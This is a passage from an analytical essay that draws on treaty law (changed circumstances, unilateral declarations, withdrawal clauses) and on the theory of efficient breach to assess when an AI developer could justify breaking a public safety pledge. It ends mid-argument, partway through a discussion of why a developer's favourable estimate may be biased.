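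Article 62 also has two exclusions. A state cannot use it to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary, or when the change results from the state's own breach of an obligation to another party. The second exclusion is narrower than the English rule on self-induced frustration, under which the carrier in *The Super Servant Two* lost its excuse through a lawful business decision. A state that meets all the conditions may withdraw from the treaty or suspend it.

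A state that meets the conditions must still follow the procedure in articles 65 to 68 before it can leave the treaty. It must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why. Except in cases of special urgency, it must give them at least three months to object. It can withdraw the notice at any time before the notice takes effect. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. After twelve months without one, either side can take the dispute to a commission of five conciliators, which has twelve months to report.

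The commission's report is only a recommendation. The convention lets a party take a few kinds of dispute to the International Court of Justice, but not claims of changed circumstances. A state that makes such a claim must therefore give its reasons and hear the other parties' response, but nobody can make a binding decision on the claim unless the parties have agreed on a judge elsewhere.

### Iceland's fishing zone

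The International Court of Justice (1973) considered the doctrine in a dispute about fishing off Iceland. In 1961, Britain recognized an exclusive Icelandic fishing zone of 12 miles and agreed to withdraw its boats over three years. Iceland promised six months' notice of any further extension, and both countries agreed that either could take a dispute about the extension to the Court. Ten years later, Iceland announced that it would extend the zone to 50 miles. When Britain sued, Iceland replied that the agreement no longer applied and refused to take part in the case.

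Iceland had pointed to two changes, one of them in legal opinion. By 1971 so many states accepted 12-mile zones that Britain's recognition of Iceland's zone, which Iceland had obtained by promising to go to court, seemed worthless. The judges accepted that Iceland's motive for making the agreement might have disappeared. But the agreement was also meant to give the parties a way to settle later claims, and that purpose had not changed. Iceland had also already benefited from the agreement, including from the departure of the British boats, so it could not now abandon its own obligations.

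The other change was in fishing itself. Iceland argued that more efficient fleets threatened the stocks on which its people depended. Britain replied that the total catch of bottom-dwelling fish had varied little since 1960, because each trawler caught more but there were fewer of them. The Court did not need to decide who was right. Even a disastrous change in fishing would bear only on whether Iceland could extend its zone, not on its duty to defend the extension in court, which had "remained precisely what it was". The judges voted 14 to 1 for the ruling, according to the International Court of Justice's summary, *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973).

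An excuse from one obligation leaves the others in force, as it did for the landlord in *Baily v De Crespigny*. Suppose a developer has promised to run a certain test before release and to publish the results of its safety testing. If the test turns out to be useless, the developer has an argument for dropping it, but still owes the public the results of whatever tests it runs instead.

Britain had also argued that changed circumstances never entitle a party to end a treaty on its own. It said the doctrine only lets a party ask for termination and, if the other side refuses, take the matter to someone with power to decide. The Court did not rule on whether this is true in general, because the 1961 agreement already provided for a judge to decide the dispute.

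### Hungary and the Danube dams

Hungary presented a much longer list of changes to the International Court of Justice (1997). In 1977 it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build and run a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later stopped most of its share of the work, largely because it feared environmental damage. Czechoslovakia responded by building a substitute, Variant C, that would divert the river on its own territory. On May 19, 1992, Hungary announced that it would end the treaty six days later. The Court ruled that none of the changes Hungary cited justified ending the treaty.

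| What Hungary said had changed | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|
| The politics of both countries, which had been socialist in 1977 | The treaty was about energy, flood control and navigation, and its purpose was not closely tied to the political order |
| The economics, since both countries now had market economies and the project looked less profitable | The old economic system was not an essential basis of consent, and profits had not fallen far enough to transform the obligations |
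| Knowledge of environmental damage | This was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had articles that let the parties take it into account |
| Environmental law | The same answer applied |

The Court also considered the changes together and reached the same result. It concluded from the negative wording of article 62 that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

The answer on environmental knowledge matters most for safety pledges. Three articles of the treaty required the parties to protect water quality, nature and fishing, and left the means to a joint plan that they could revise. Because the parties could respond to new science by revising the plan, new science was not grounds for ending the treaty. A developer whose framework provides for revision as understanding improves is in a similar position. It has good reason to use the revision process, but will find it hard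 to argue that better understanding has ended the commitment.

Hungary's other arguments also failed. It claimed a state of necessity, but the judges held that necessity does not end a treaty and only excuses a state from performing it while the emergency lasts. Hungary also complained that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty by diverting the river. But the diversion began in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice, and Hungary had helped to cause it by abandoning its own work. Both sides had broken the treaty, but the judges thought that letting one party set it aside for that reason would be a disturbing precedent. According to the International Court of Justice's press release *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the Court called on both countries to carry out the treaty, taking account of what had happened since 1989.

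### The wine importer's case

A year later, a claim of changed circumstances did succeed before the Court of Justice of the European Communities, in *A. Racke (External relations)* (1998). Under a 1980 agreement, the European Community charged reduced customs duties on Yugoslav goods, and either side could end the agreement with six months' notice. In November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war, the Community suspended the agreement with immediate effect. Racke, a German company that had imported wine from Kosovo, received a bill for the difference in duty and challenged it.

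The German court that referred the case doubted that the collapse of Yugoslavia, though plainly a fundamental change, had radically altered the Community's obligations, because the agreement was mainly economic. Customs officers could still charge a lower duty on wine during a war. The court also asked whether the Community could skip the notice and waiting period in article 65.

The European judges nevertheless upheld the suspension, according to Kokott and Hoffmeister in *A. Racke GMBH & Co. v. Hauptzollamt Mainz*. They asked only whether the Council, which represents the member governments, had made a manifest error in concluding that all the doctrine's conditions were met. They found no such error, because the agreement assumed peace in Yugoslavia and there was little point in encouraging trade with a country that was breaking up. They also held that the detailed steps in article 65 did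 not bind the Community, which was not a party to the Vienna Convention.

The standard of review explains much of the contrast with the Danube case. The International Court of Justice applied the conditions itself, in a dispute between the two countries concerned. The European judges were reviewing a decision by their own Community's institutions, at the request of a wine importer, and Yugoslavia took no part. A reviewer who looks only for obvious mistakes will usually side with a promisor who has a respectable argument, even one that a neutral judge would have rejected.

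### France's promise to stop testing

Unlike treaties, most safety pledges involve no bargain. A closer parallel in international law is the unilateral declaration, in which a state publicly commits itself without asking for anything in return. The leading case on such declarations concerned France's nuclear tests in the South Pacific.

France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972. In May 1973 Australia sued at the International Court of Justice to stop the tests, and New Zealand brought a parallel case. France did not appear, and it carried out two more series of tests despite the Court's interim order to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia.

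In 1974 French officials began announcing that testing would move underground. In June the president's office said that France would be "in a position" to do so after that summer's tests. The French embassy in New Zealand wrote in a note that these atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". In July the president told a press conference that he had made it clear that this round would be the last. In October the defense minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had left out the embassy's qualification, he confirmed that he had.

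The International Court of Justice (1974) held that these statements, taken together, bound France. A public declaration binds a state if the state intends it to. The declaration can be spoken or written, and no one has to give anything in return, accept it or reply to it. The Court based this rule on good faith, which is also the basis of the duty to keep treaties. France had addressed the whole world and had to assume that other states might rely on what it said. The Court added that France had not made its commitment in implicit reliance on "an arbitrary power of reconsideration", so France's silence about whether it could change its mind did not leave it free to do so at will.

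The Court then dismissed the case by 9 votes to 6, because Australia had obtained what it wanted (*Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v France)*). Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, in *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, denied that Australia's claim had lost its object. Australia had also asked for a ruling that the tests were illegal, which it never got. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the case, noted that the Court chose not to confront that issue and that France might well have ignored an unfavorable decision.

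There is some reason to suspect that the judges found a binding promise in the French statements because this let them avoid a harder question. Australia was the main beneficiary of that promise, yet its own attorney general had told its Senate in September that the statements fell far short of an undertaking.

Later decisions were more cautious. In 1975 the president of Mali told a journalist that his government would accept a mediation commission's ruling on its disputed border with Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), even if the commission drew the line through Mali's capital. In 1986 judges of the same court held that his statement did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have accepted the commission's authority by an ordinary agreement and had not done so. France, by contrast, had no obvious way to bind itself to the whole world except by a declaration.

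The Court also reads declarations narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. When France resumed underground testing in the Pacific in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case it had decided in 1974. The judges refused because the 1974 ruling concerned atmospheric tests.

### When a state can take a declaration back

The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of lawyers that works to codify international law, drew ten guiding principles from these cases. A declaration creates obligations only if it is clear and specific and comes from someone with authority to bind the state, such as a head of government or foreign minister. When in doubt, readers should interpret it narrowly, starting with the text. The Commission also noted that a commitment can arise from a series of statements, none of which would have bound the state alone.

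Principle 10 deals with changes of mind. A state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Three factors help to determine whether a revocation is arbitrary:

- any specific terms in the declaration about revoking it;
- how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it;
- how far there has been a fundamental change in the circumstances.

Under the Commission's commentary, a state keeps some power to withdraw or amend its declaration but may not use that power arbitrarily. Reliance weighs against the state when others have changed their position to their detriment or suffered some other harm. A change of circumstances can justify withdrawal or amendment only within the strict limits of article 62, so the reasons that failed for Iceland and Hungary should also fail for declarations. The list of factors is open-ended, and the Commission did not rank them.

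That leaves some hard cases unresolved, such as when a state faces a fundamental change after others have relied heavily on its word. It would be reasonable to let the state withdraw, but only after it gives the others enough warning to adjust. The Commission did not adopt this position, although the notice rules for treaties offer some support for it.

### From states to companies

France's statements resemble a developer's safety pledge. Both address the world at large, usually without a bargain or an identifiable promisee who could release the speaker. In each case the speaker hopes to gain from being believed. France's critics demanded an assurance, as legislators and customers do from AI developers. The Commission's point about a series of statements also applies to developers. A developer may publish a cautiously worded framework while its chief executive describes the same commitments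 to a legislature in much firmer terms. On the reasoning in the French case, an interpreter should read the two together.

The parallel has little legal force, however. The rules on declarations apply only to states, so a developer's public statement cannot bind it under international law. The Court justified its rule by the need for trust between states, which have few other ways to make commitments enforceable. Companies have many, such as signing a contract with a government or accepting a license condition, and a developer that chooses a "voluntary" pledge instead looks more like Mali than like France. The requirement of clear and specific language would also exclude many pledges, including those in which a company says it "may consider" a pause.

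Developers would often do well under the first factor of principle 10 too. The French government had not reserved a right to revise its commitment, whereas many safety frameworks state that they will change. But a clause that allows revision does not justify every revision. If the framework gives new evidence as the reason for revising, a developer that has such evidence can fairly cite the clause. A developer that revises because the promised safeguard has become inconvenient has a much weaker case.

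Principle 10 is more useful as a moral test. It requires neither consideration nor a plaintiff, so it can apply where contract law offers little, and it counts reliance without making the whole duty depend on it. For example, a developer might promise without qualification to let outside experts test each major model before release, and a government agency might then hire staff for the work and drop its plan to make such testing compulsory. If the developer cancelled the arrangement because it delayed products by a month, it would fail on all three factors, because it reserved no right to cancel, the agency relied on the promise, and the delay is not a change in circumstances, since testing always takes time. If every qualified tester had closed, the developer would have a reasonable case for suspending the promise until another one opened.

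### Writing the exit into the treaty

States that expect to want to withdraw from a treaty can negotiate the right to do so in advance. Arms-control treaties have a standard withdrawal clause, which appeared in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Under article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events", related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and identify those events. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, used almost the same words but required six months' notice to the other party.

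The formula is much easier to satisfy than article 62. The events need not be unforeseen or transform the obligations. Above all, the withdrawing state decides for itself whether the events have jeopardized its interests, but it must give its reasons and continue to comply until the notice period ends.

The United States used the clause on December 13, 2001. It gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because other states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to deliver them. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, and work on a missile interceptor site in Alaska began within days. President Putin called the decision a mistake but acknowledged that the treaty allowed it.

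Under article 62, the American claim would have faced some difficulty. The spread of missiles to other countries was foreseeable in 1972, and it did not change the treaty's requirement to refrain from building certain defenses. Under the withdrawal clause, the United States did not have to argue these points. It gave Russia six months' notice and a reason for leaving, and did not need to accuse Russia of a breach or stretch the doctrine of changed circumstances.

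A state can also try to shorten the notice period. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it declared that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of notice remained. The other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

Some treaties give much longer protection to those who relied on them. The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investors in the energy sector, and under article 47, investments made before a state withdraws keep that protection for 20 years. A state that hopes to avoid this by pleading changed circumstances can make that plea only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*.

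METR's proposed escape clause for developers that fear a reckless rival works much like a supreme-interests clause, since the developer judges for itself but has to announce its decision. However, the clause has no fixed notice period, and notice restrains a developer only if it lasts longer than the work the developer wants to be free to do. If a company can finish training and release a model in four months, six months' notice would hold back that model, but two weeks' notice would delay it very little.

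## The theory of efficient breach in contract law

The theory of efficient breach concerns a promisor who deliberately breaks a contract without a good excuse and pays the other party for its loss. A promisor with a good excuse pays nothing. The theory holds that an efficient breach, one that yields more than it costs, is acceptable and even desirable. Katz, in *Virtue Ethics and Efficient Breach*, calls efficient breach probably the most influential concept in the economic analysis of contract law and certainly the most controversial.

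Lawyers usually trace the idea of efficient breach to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes advised anyone who wanted to understand the law to view it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what the courts will do to him. For such a man, the duty to keep a contract is just "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Holmes cited the seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke, who objected to a lawsuit that would have forced a man to grant a lease he had promised. Coke thought the man had intended to choose between granting the lease and paying damages. Holmes knew that courts sometimes order people to keep their contracts and imprison those who refuse, but he treated these cases as exceptions.

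Holmes described the law, and economists later turned his description into a recommendation. In *Efficient Breach*, Klass (2014) credits Robert Birmingham with introducing the theory in a 1970 article and Richard Posner with making it influential through his 1972 textbook, *Economic Analysis of Law*. The theory offered an answer to a question Fuller and Perdue had raised in the 1930s. They understood why a court would compensate people for what they lost by relying on a promise, but not why it would also award them the profit they had expected. Posner argued that a remedy should give promisors a reason to perform unless performance would waste resources, and that expectation damages do this. In *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker*, Posner later developed Holmes's view that a contract is an option to perform or pay.

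### The rule and a worked sale

Let *G* be what the promisor gains by breaching instead of performing, before paying any damages, and let *L* be what the promisee loses. Breach is efficient when *G* > *L*. A promisor who cares only about money will breach when *G* exceeds the damages, *D*. If the court sets *D* = *L*, this promisor will breach exactly when breach is efficient.

Suppose a seller can make a machine for 80 and has agreed to sell it for 100 to a buyer who values it at 120. Each expects to gain 20. Before the buyer has paid or spent anything, a third party who values the machine at 150 offers the seller that full amount. The seller can make only one machine, and the buyer cannot get another elsewhere.

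If the seller performs, it makes 20. If it breaches, it makes 70 on the sale to the third party, pays the buyer 20 in damages and keeps 50, so it breaches. The buyer still has its gain of 20, and the machine goes to the party that values it most. In the rule's terms, *G* is 50 (the difference between the two prices) and *L* is 20.

If the third party offers 110, the seller performs, because it would make 30 on the sale and have only 10 left after paying damages. This is efficient because the machine is worth more to the buyer than to the third party, even though the third party offered more than the contract price. The seller gains by breaching only if the offer is above 120.

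These results depend on the court getting the damages right:

| Third party's offer | Damages | Seller's profit from performing | Seller's profit from breaching | What the seller does | Effect on total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 | 20 | 50 | Breaches | Gain of 30 |
| 110 | 20 | 20 | 10 | Performs | Avoids a loss of 10 |
| 110 | 5 | 20 | 25 | Breaches | Loss of 10 |
| 150 | 60 | 20 | 10 | Performs | Misses a gain of 30 |

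With damages of only 5, the seller accepts the offer of 110 and is 5 better off than if it had performed. But the buyer loses 20 and gets back 5, so together they are 10 worse off. Any offer between 105 and 120 would lead to an inefficient breach. Damages of 60 cause the opposite problem, because the seller turns down an offer that could have made everyone better off.

The rule also applies when costs rise. If the seller's cost rises from 80 to 110, it would lose 10 by performing and 20 by breaching, so it builds the machine, which is still worth more than it costs to make. If the cost rises to 130, the seller would lose 30 by performing, so it prefers to breach and pay the 20. English judges would hold the seller to its contract in both cases, as they held the builders in *Davis* to theirs, but the usual remedy for breach is only damages.

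### Who keeps the gain

The third party could also have got the machine without any breach if the seller had delivered it to the buyer and the buyer had resold it for 150. The total profit would still have been 70, but the buyer would have made 50 and the seller 20. Where resale is easy, the seller's breach gives the extra 30 to the seller instead of the buyer, without increasing the total profit.

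Critics of the theory think the seller has no right to that money. One of the best known is Friedmann (1989), who wrote *The Efficient Breach Fallacy*. The seller had promised the machine to the buyer, and it seems odd that breaking that promise should entitle the seller to all the profit from a better offer.

One reply is that the buyer often could not have made the same profit. The buyer may not know the third party, or the seller may want to use its workshop for something else, which the buyer could not have resold. When the seller's costs rise, breach lets it avoid a loss, and there is no better offer for either party to accept.

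Economists also reply that the buyer has already received its share through the price. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an offer of 150, so the extra gain of 30 is worth 3 on average when the parties sign. If the law lets the seller breach and pay damages, the seller keeps all 3. If the seller must buy its way out and the two parties split the gain, each can expect 1.50. The seller will therefore charge about 1.50 more for a contract it cannot leave without the buyer's consent. Klass compares a buyer who pays the lower price and then complains about the breach to someone who chooses a cheap insurance policy and then complains about the deductible.

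This argument is a good one for companies that negotiate prices and understand the remedies. It is much weaker for a buyer who did not know what the law would let the seller do, and it does not work for someone who relied on a promise but never paid for it, since that person received no discount.

### Other remedies that would work as well

In 1972 Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways for the law to protect what someone is entitled to. Under a property rule, nobody can take it without the holder's consent, so anyone who wants it must pay what the holder asks. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without consent but must pay an amount that a court sets. As Markovits and Schwartz summarize the scheme in *Who Owns What?*, courts enforce property rules by injunction and liability rules by awarding damages.

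Expectation damages are a liability rule. The corresponding property rule is specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. A promisor under such an order can get out of the contract only if the promisee agrees to release them, and they usually have to pay for that release.

The machine would still go to the third party under a property rule. The seller stands to gain 50 by selling to the third party instead of the buyer, and the buyer stands to gain 20 from delivery, so both gain if the buyer releases the seller for any sum between 20 and 50. If they settle on 35, each ends up with 35. The parties can also bargain if the law provides no damages at all. A seller offered 110 by a third party gains only 10 by breaching, so the buyer can pay the seller a little more than that to deliver.

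These are applications of the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining takes little time or money, a right will end up with whoever values it most, no matter who had it first. The choice of remedy then affects only how the parties share the money. In *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, Markovits and Schwartz (2011) call the standard theory "vacuous" because it assumes conditions in which every remedy leads to an efficient result. Markovits and Schwartz (2012) list these conditions in a reply to critics. One is that the parties can prove all the relevant economic facts to a court.

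To defend expectation damages, an economist therefore has to show that they have lower transaction costs than the alternatives. They save the parties from haggling over an exit price, which can be slow and bitter because neither can turn to anyone else. But someone has to measure the promisee's loss, whereas in a negotiation each side already knows its own position. Ian Macneil complained in 1982 that it is easy to pick the transaction costs that prove whatever one wants. Klass, who quotes him, thinks the question is empirical and that there is very little data on it.

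Disgorgement, another alternative, makes the promisor hand over its gain from the breach, whatever the promisee lost. In the example, the seller would pay the buyer 50 and be left with 20, the same as if it had performed. American courts traditionally reserved this remedy for a few kinds of cases. In one such case, a former CIA agent who published a book without the review his contract required had to give the agency his profits. More recently, some courts have been willing to order disgorgement for ordinary breaches.

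Richard Brooks proposed in 2006 that the promisee should choose between performance and money. The seller would have to deliver unless the buyer chose to cancel and collect the seller's gain instead. With an offer of 150, the buyer would cancel and collect 50, which is more than the 20 it would gain from delivery. With an offer of 110, the seller's gain would be only 10, so the buyer would insist on the machine. The outcome is as efficient as under expectation damages, but a court would have to measure the seller's gain instead of the buyer's loss.

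Brooks's proposal shows that efficiency alone does not give a promisor the right to breach and pay damages. Someone who thinks resources should go where they are worth most can consistently hold that the promisee should decide whether the promisor must perform.

### When damages fall short

Shavell (2009) defends the theory in *Why Breach of Contract May Not Be Immoral*, but says that expectation damages often fail to cover the promisee's whole loss. Courts are reluctant to count losses that are hard to measure, such as lost profits or the special value something had for one person. They tend to leave out losses the promisor could not reasonably have foreseen, and their awards rarely reflect long delays. Victims also do not recover their legal costs. If a lawyer charges $250 an hour and a case takes 20 hours, suing over a loss of less than $5,000 makes no sense, so a promisor can cause smaller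 losses without paying anything.

A promisor who expects to pay too little will breach too often, like the seller who faced damages of 5. Even a promisor who expects to pay full damages may not know the amount. The seller in the example has to know that the machine is worth 120 to the buyer, but a buyer who wants a low price has good reason to keep that number secret.

Full compensation can make the promisee careless, even when it gives the promisor the right incentive. Klass describes a buyer who can save $40 by spending $200 on equipment before the seller delivers. If there is a 20% chance that the seller will breach and the equipment will be wasted, the expected value of buying early is 0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $200, or −$8, so the buyer should wait. But if the seller would have to cover the wasted $200, the buyer has no reason to wait.

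Some breaches are not efficient at any level of damages. A buyer who takes delivery and then refuses to pay has not moved anything to a better use, and neither has an insurer who delays paying a claim it knows to be valid. Posner wanted the law to punish promisors who simply take advantage of the other side. Klass adds that it is rarely efficient to break a duty to keep records, share information or allow audits, because these duties exist to show whether the promisor has kept its other promises.

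Robert Cooter's work on prices and sanctions offers a general way to decide which breaches to allow for a fee. If officials can measure the harm an act does but do not know how much of the activity is desirable, they should charge a price for it. If they know what conduct they want but cannot reliably measure the harm from departures, they should forbid departures and set a penalty high enough to deter them. Expectation damages are a price, and they suit the sale of a machine because a court can find out roughly what the machine was worth to the buyer. They suit a promise much less well when the harm from breaking it is very uncertain.

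The simple version of the theory has lost most of its support among economists because of these criticisms. *The Myth of Optimal Expectation Damages* (Arnold, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) notes that the criticism has come from within law and economics. A reviewer of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, complained that many professors still teach the simple version uncritically and called it "an analytical disaster". Klass defends a more modest version, in which the parties usually know best which remedy suits their deal and the law should often let them choose it.

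### Paying as a way of performing

Markovits and Schwartz reject the standard argument for expectation damages but defend the damages themselves. They think a typical commercial contract promises either to deliver the goods or to pay the buyer the profit it would have made from them. On this view, a seller who pays instead of delivering has kept the contract, and only a seller who does neither has broken it. They call efficient breach a myth because they conclude that no true breach is efficient.

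Their main evidence is what well-informed parties would choose. A buyer who gives up the right to insist on delivery pays a lower price, and both sides avoid the cost of negotiating an exit later. Coke interpreted the promise to grant a lease in much the same way.

The obvious objection is that most contracts do not say that a party may choose between delivery and payment. In 1881 Frederick Pollock wrote that a man who orders a coat from his tailor wants the coat, not insurance against not getting it. Shiffrin (2012), in *Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?*, also found it unpersuasive to read this choice into contracts. Even if it would be sensible for two companies to agree to such a choice, it does not follow that they did.

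Markovits and Schwartz limit their claim to commercial dealings. They say it would be a mistake to offer a friend $50 after canceling dinner. Their interpretation therefore makes sense only where both sides would see money as an adequate substitute for what was promised, and where there is someone to pay.

### What the parties would have agreed

Shavell set out a different defense in *Is Breach of Contract Immoral?* (2006) and expanded it three years later. He starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete. A contract to clear snow from a driveway might specify whether the work continues on Christmas Day, but it probably won't cover the theft of the snowplow. Such terms take time to write, and most would never matter.

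Shavell thinks that if a contract explicitly covers an event, the parties have a moral duty to follow the contract. If it does not, their duty is to do what they would have agreed to had they discussed the event. He argues that they would have required performance only if it cost the seller less than it was worth to the buyer. Suppose that after a theft, clearing the snow would cost the seller $300, and the buyer values a clear driveway at $100. Both would prefer a contract that let the seller pay $110 instead. The buyer would be $10 better off than with a clear driveway, and the seller would save $190. They would therefore never knowingly choose a contract that required the seller to clear the snow after a theft.

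The buyer usually cannot check what the work would have cost, but can infer something about it from the seller's choice to pay damages. If a clear driveway is worth $200 to the buyer and the seller prefers to pay full damages, the work must have cost the seller more than $200. The parties would then have excused the seller, so on Shavell's view the breach was not immoral. But if a court would award only $50, the seller will also breach when the work costs $150, and the parties would have required performance in that case. Shavell accepts that many real breaches are morally suspect because damages are so often too low.

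In an earlier critique, Shiffrin objected that a seller may know much more than the buyer about the risk of a theft, and perhaps should have raised it. Shavell replied that he had set aside unequal information, and that his conclusions would differ for a seller who failed to disclose what it knew. This is a large concession, since the promisor often knows more than the promisee about what could go wrong.

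His argument also does not support a promisor who breaks a contract in circumstances that the contract explicitly covers. If the contract says that the seller must clear the snow even after a theft, the seller has a duty to do so, whatever it offers to pay. The same goes for contracts meant to fix a risk in advance, such as an agreement between two traders on the price of wheat in two years. Klass says that a party cannot breach such a contract efficiently, because it exists to allocate a risk and not to move goods to a better use.

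### What the theory requires

Even in its most defensible form, the theory justifies a breach only if four conditions hold:

1. Someone can measure the loss. If *L* is unknown, nobody can tell whether *G* is larger, and a court cannot set damages that would give the promisor the right incentive. A rough estimate may be good enough for a machine with a market price, but not for a loss that could be anywhere between trivial and enormous.
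2. There is an identifiable promisee. Somebody has to be able to say what performance was worth, receive the money and sue if it does not arrive. Where a property rule applies, somebody also has to be able to grant a release.
3. The promisor actually pays. Economists sometimes call a breach efficient when the promisor merely could have compensated the promisee and still come out ahead. But without payment the promisee is simply worse off. Payment also tests the promisor's claim that the breach is worth more than it costs, because a promisor who pays nothing will find breach attractive even when *G* is tiny.
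4. The breach does no uncompensated harm to anyone else. The formula counts only the promisor's gain and the promisee's loss. Suppose a contractor has agreed to fit a filter to a factory chimney. The filter is worth 20 to the owner, who wants to avoid complaints, and 100 to the neighbors who breathe the smoke. If the contractor gains 50 by taking another job and pays the owner 20, the breach looks efficient on paper, but the neighbors have lost 100 and received nothing.

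## Whether efficient breach can justify breaking a public safety pledge

A developer that breaks a safety pledge could borrow the economists' argument that the gains from the breach exceeded the losses. Suppose it has promised not to release any model that could help someone make a biological weapon until certain safeguards are ready. The safeguards are running six months late, and the developer releases such a model without them. The theory of efficient breach would justify this release only if someone could measure the loss, an identifiable promisee could claim compensation for it, the developer paid, and nobody else suffered uncompensated harm.

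### How a pledge fares under the theory's conditions

Most of the loss is an increase in the probability of a disaster. If the release adds one chance in 10,000 of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion. But nobody can reliably tell one chance in 10,000 from one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, so the expected loss could also be $10 billion or $100 million. A release worth $2 billion to the developer looks efficient if the expected loss is $100 million or $1 billion, but looks like a serious mistake if it is $10 billion.

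Everyone the disaster could reach stands to lose, including many people who have never heard of the company. None of them can act for the others in deciding what the pause was worth, accepting money for it or agreeing to give it up. A government could perhaps speak for its own citizens, but an engineered disease would spread beyond its borders.

The developer also compensates nobody for breaking its pledge. It could reply that governments often build roads without compensating everyone who loses from them, partly because people who lose from one project may gain from the next. That defense is weaker here because the profit from broken pledges goes to a few companies, while everyone bears the risk.

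Harm to outsiders is a side effect in an ordinary contract, but preventing it is the whole purpose of a safety pledge. The pledge is like a contract to fit a filter to a factory chimney that is meant to benefit only the neighbors.

Even a law requiring developers to pay damages for breaking their pledges would not fully solve the problem. A company worth $500 billion could cover at most a twentieth of a $10 trillion loss, and no payment compensates people who have died. Once damages would bankrupt the company, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters.

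The release is therefore not an efficient breach as the theory's more careful defenders understand it. The developer can still argue that the release left people better off overall, but it has to show this without the evidence that payment would provide.

### The company's test and society's test

Let *G* be what the developer gains by breaking the pledge and *R* what it loses in reputation, for example when customers or staff leave. If it owes no damages and cares only about its own interests, it will break the pledge when

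*G* > *R*

Society has more to consider. Let *B* be the benefit to others, such as users who get a better product sooner. Let *H* be the expected harm to others, including the added risk of disaster and the losses of those who relied on the pledge. Finally, let *C* be the damage to the credibility of later pledges. Breaking the pledge is worthwhile for society when

*G* + *B* > *H* + *C*

*R* does not appear in this second test because much of it is a transfer. Customers who leave one developer usually switch to another.

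*C* is easy to overlook because it arises later and mostly falls on others. A legislator who has watched one company drop its pledge has less reason to accept another company's pledge in place of a law. A rival that would have matched a demanding pledge may decide not to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that people had relied on the commitments Anthropic abandoned in 2026, and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other and coordinate.

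The two tests can give opposite results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that for the release during the promised pause, *G* is 50, *R* is 10, *B* is 15, *H* is 60 and *C* is 20. The company gains 40 and goes ahead, but society as a whole loses 15.

The company can also make the opposite mistake and keep a pledge when breaking it would be better for society. Suppose it has promised to publish all its safety test results, and some of them would help criminals. Withholding those results would save the company 2 but damage its reputation by 10, because outsiders would suspect a cover-up. If *B* is 30 and *H* and *C* are 5 each, society would gain 22 from the breach, but a company that considers only its own interests will publish.

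In an ordinary contract, damages align the promisor's interests with the promisee's. Here only *R* restrains the developer, and *R* depends on what outsiders notice. If a company skips a promised evaluation and nobody finds out, its reputation does not suffer, but the model is just as dangerous as if they had. The two tests are therefore likely to differ most for pledges that outsiders cannot check.

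### When the public would want the pledge broken

The best argument for breaking a pledge is that keeping it would make the people it protects less safe. If a developer had pledged to publish its test results, and they explained how to remove the safeguards from a model that millions of people had already downloaded, almost nobody would want the developer to keep its word. Cicero made a similar argument against returning a sword to its owner if he had gone mad. Developers sometimes make this argument for breaking a pledge to pause, saying that less careful rivals would take the lead.

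This argument does not require the developer to pay anyone, because the beneficiaries have no loss to compensate. It resembles Shavell's view that a promisor should do what the parties would have agreed to if they had discussed the event. If the pledge exists to reduce risk and keeping it would increase risk, its beneficiaries would presumably have agreed to an exception.

An exception of this kind covers only what safety requires, so the developer should withhold the dangerous pages and publish the rest. Its profit does not count as a reason to break the pledge, since the public would not have agreed to run a greater risk so that a company could earn more. One test is whether the developer would still want to break the pledge if it earned nothing by doing so.

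The argument is harder to make for a pause commitment. Shavell's reasoning applies only to circumstances that a commitment does not address, and a pledge to pause if safeguards are not ready already covers a delay in those safeguards. To justify breaking the pledge, the developer would need to point to some other circumstance that it did not address, and the developer usually knows much more about that circumstance than the public does.

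Members of the public may also disagree about how much risk is worth taking. A patient hoping for a new drug might accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse. When beneficiaries disagree like this, nobody can be confident about what they would have agreed to. The argument is most convincing when the breach lowers the risk to nearly everyone.

### Why a favorable estimate is not enough

A developer that honestly tries to apply society's test still has to estimate the answer, and its estimate may be too high. Let *V* = *G* + *B* − *H* − *C* be the true net value to society of breaking a pledge. Suppose that, across the occasions when developers consider breaking a pledge, *V* is normally distributed with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 10. Breaking the pledge would then benefit society about 16% of the time. Suppose also that a developer's estimate, *x*, equals *V* plus a random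 error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10.

If the estimate is +5, the expected true value is not +5. There are many more bad opportunities than good ones, so a moderately positive estimate often comes from a bad opportunity and a favorable error. The correct expectation lies between the estimate and the average for all such occasions:

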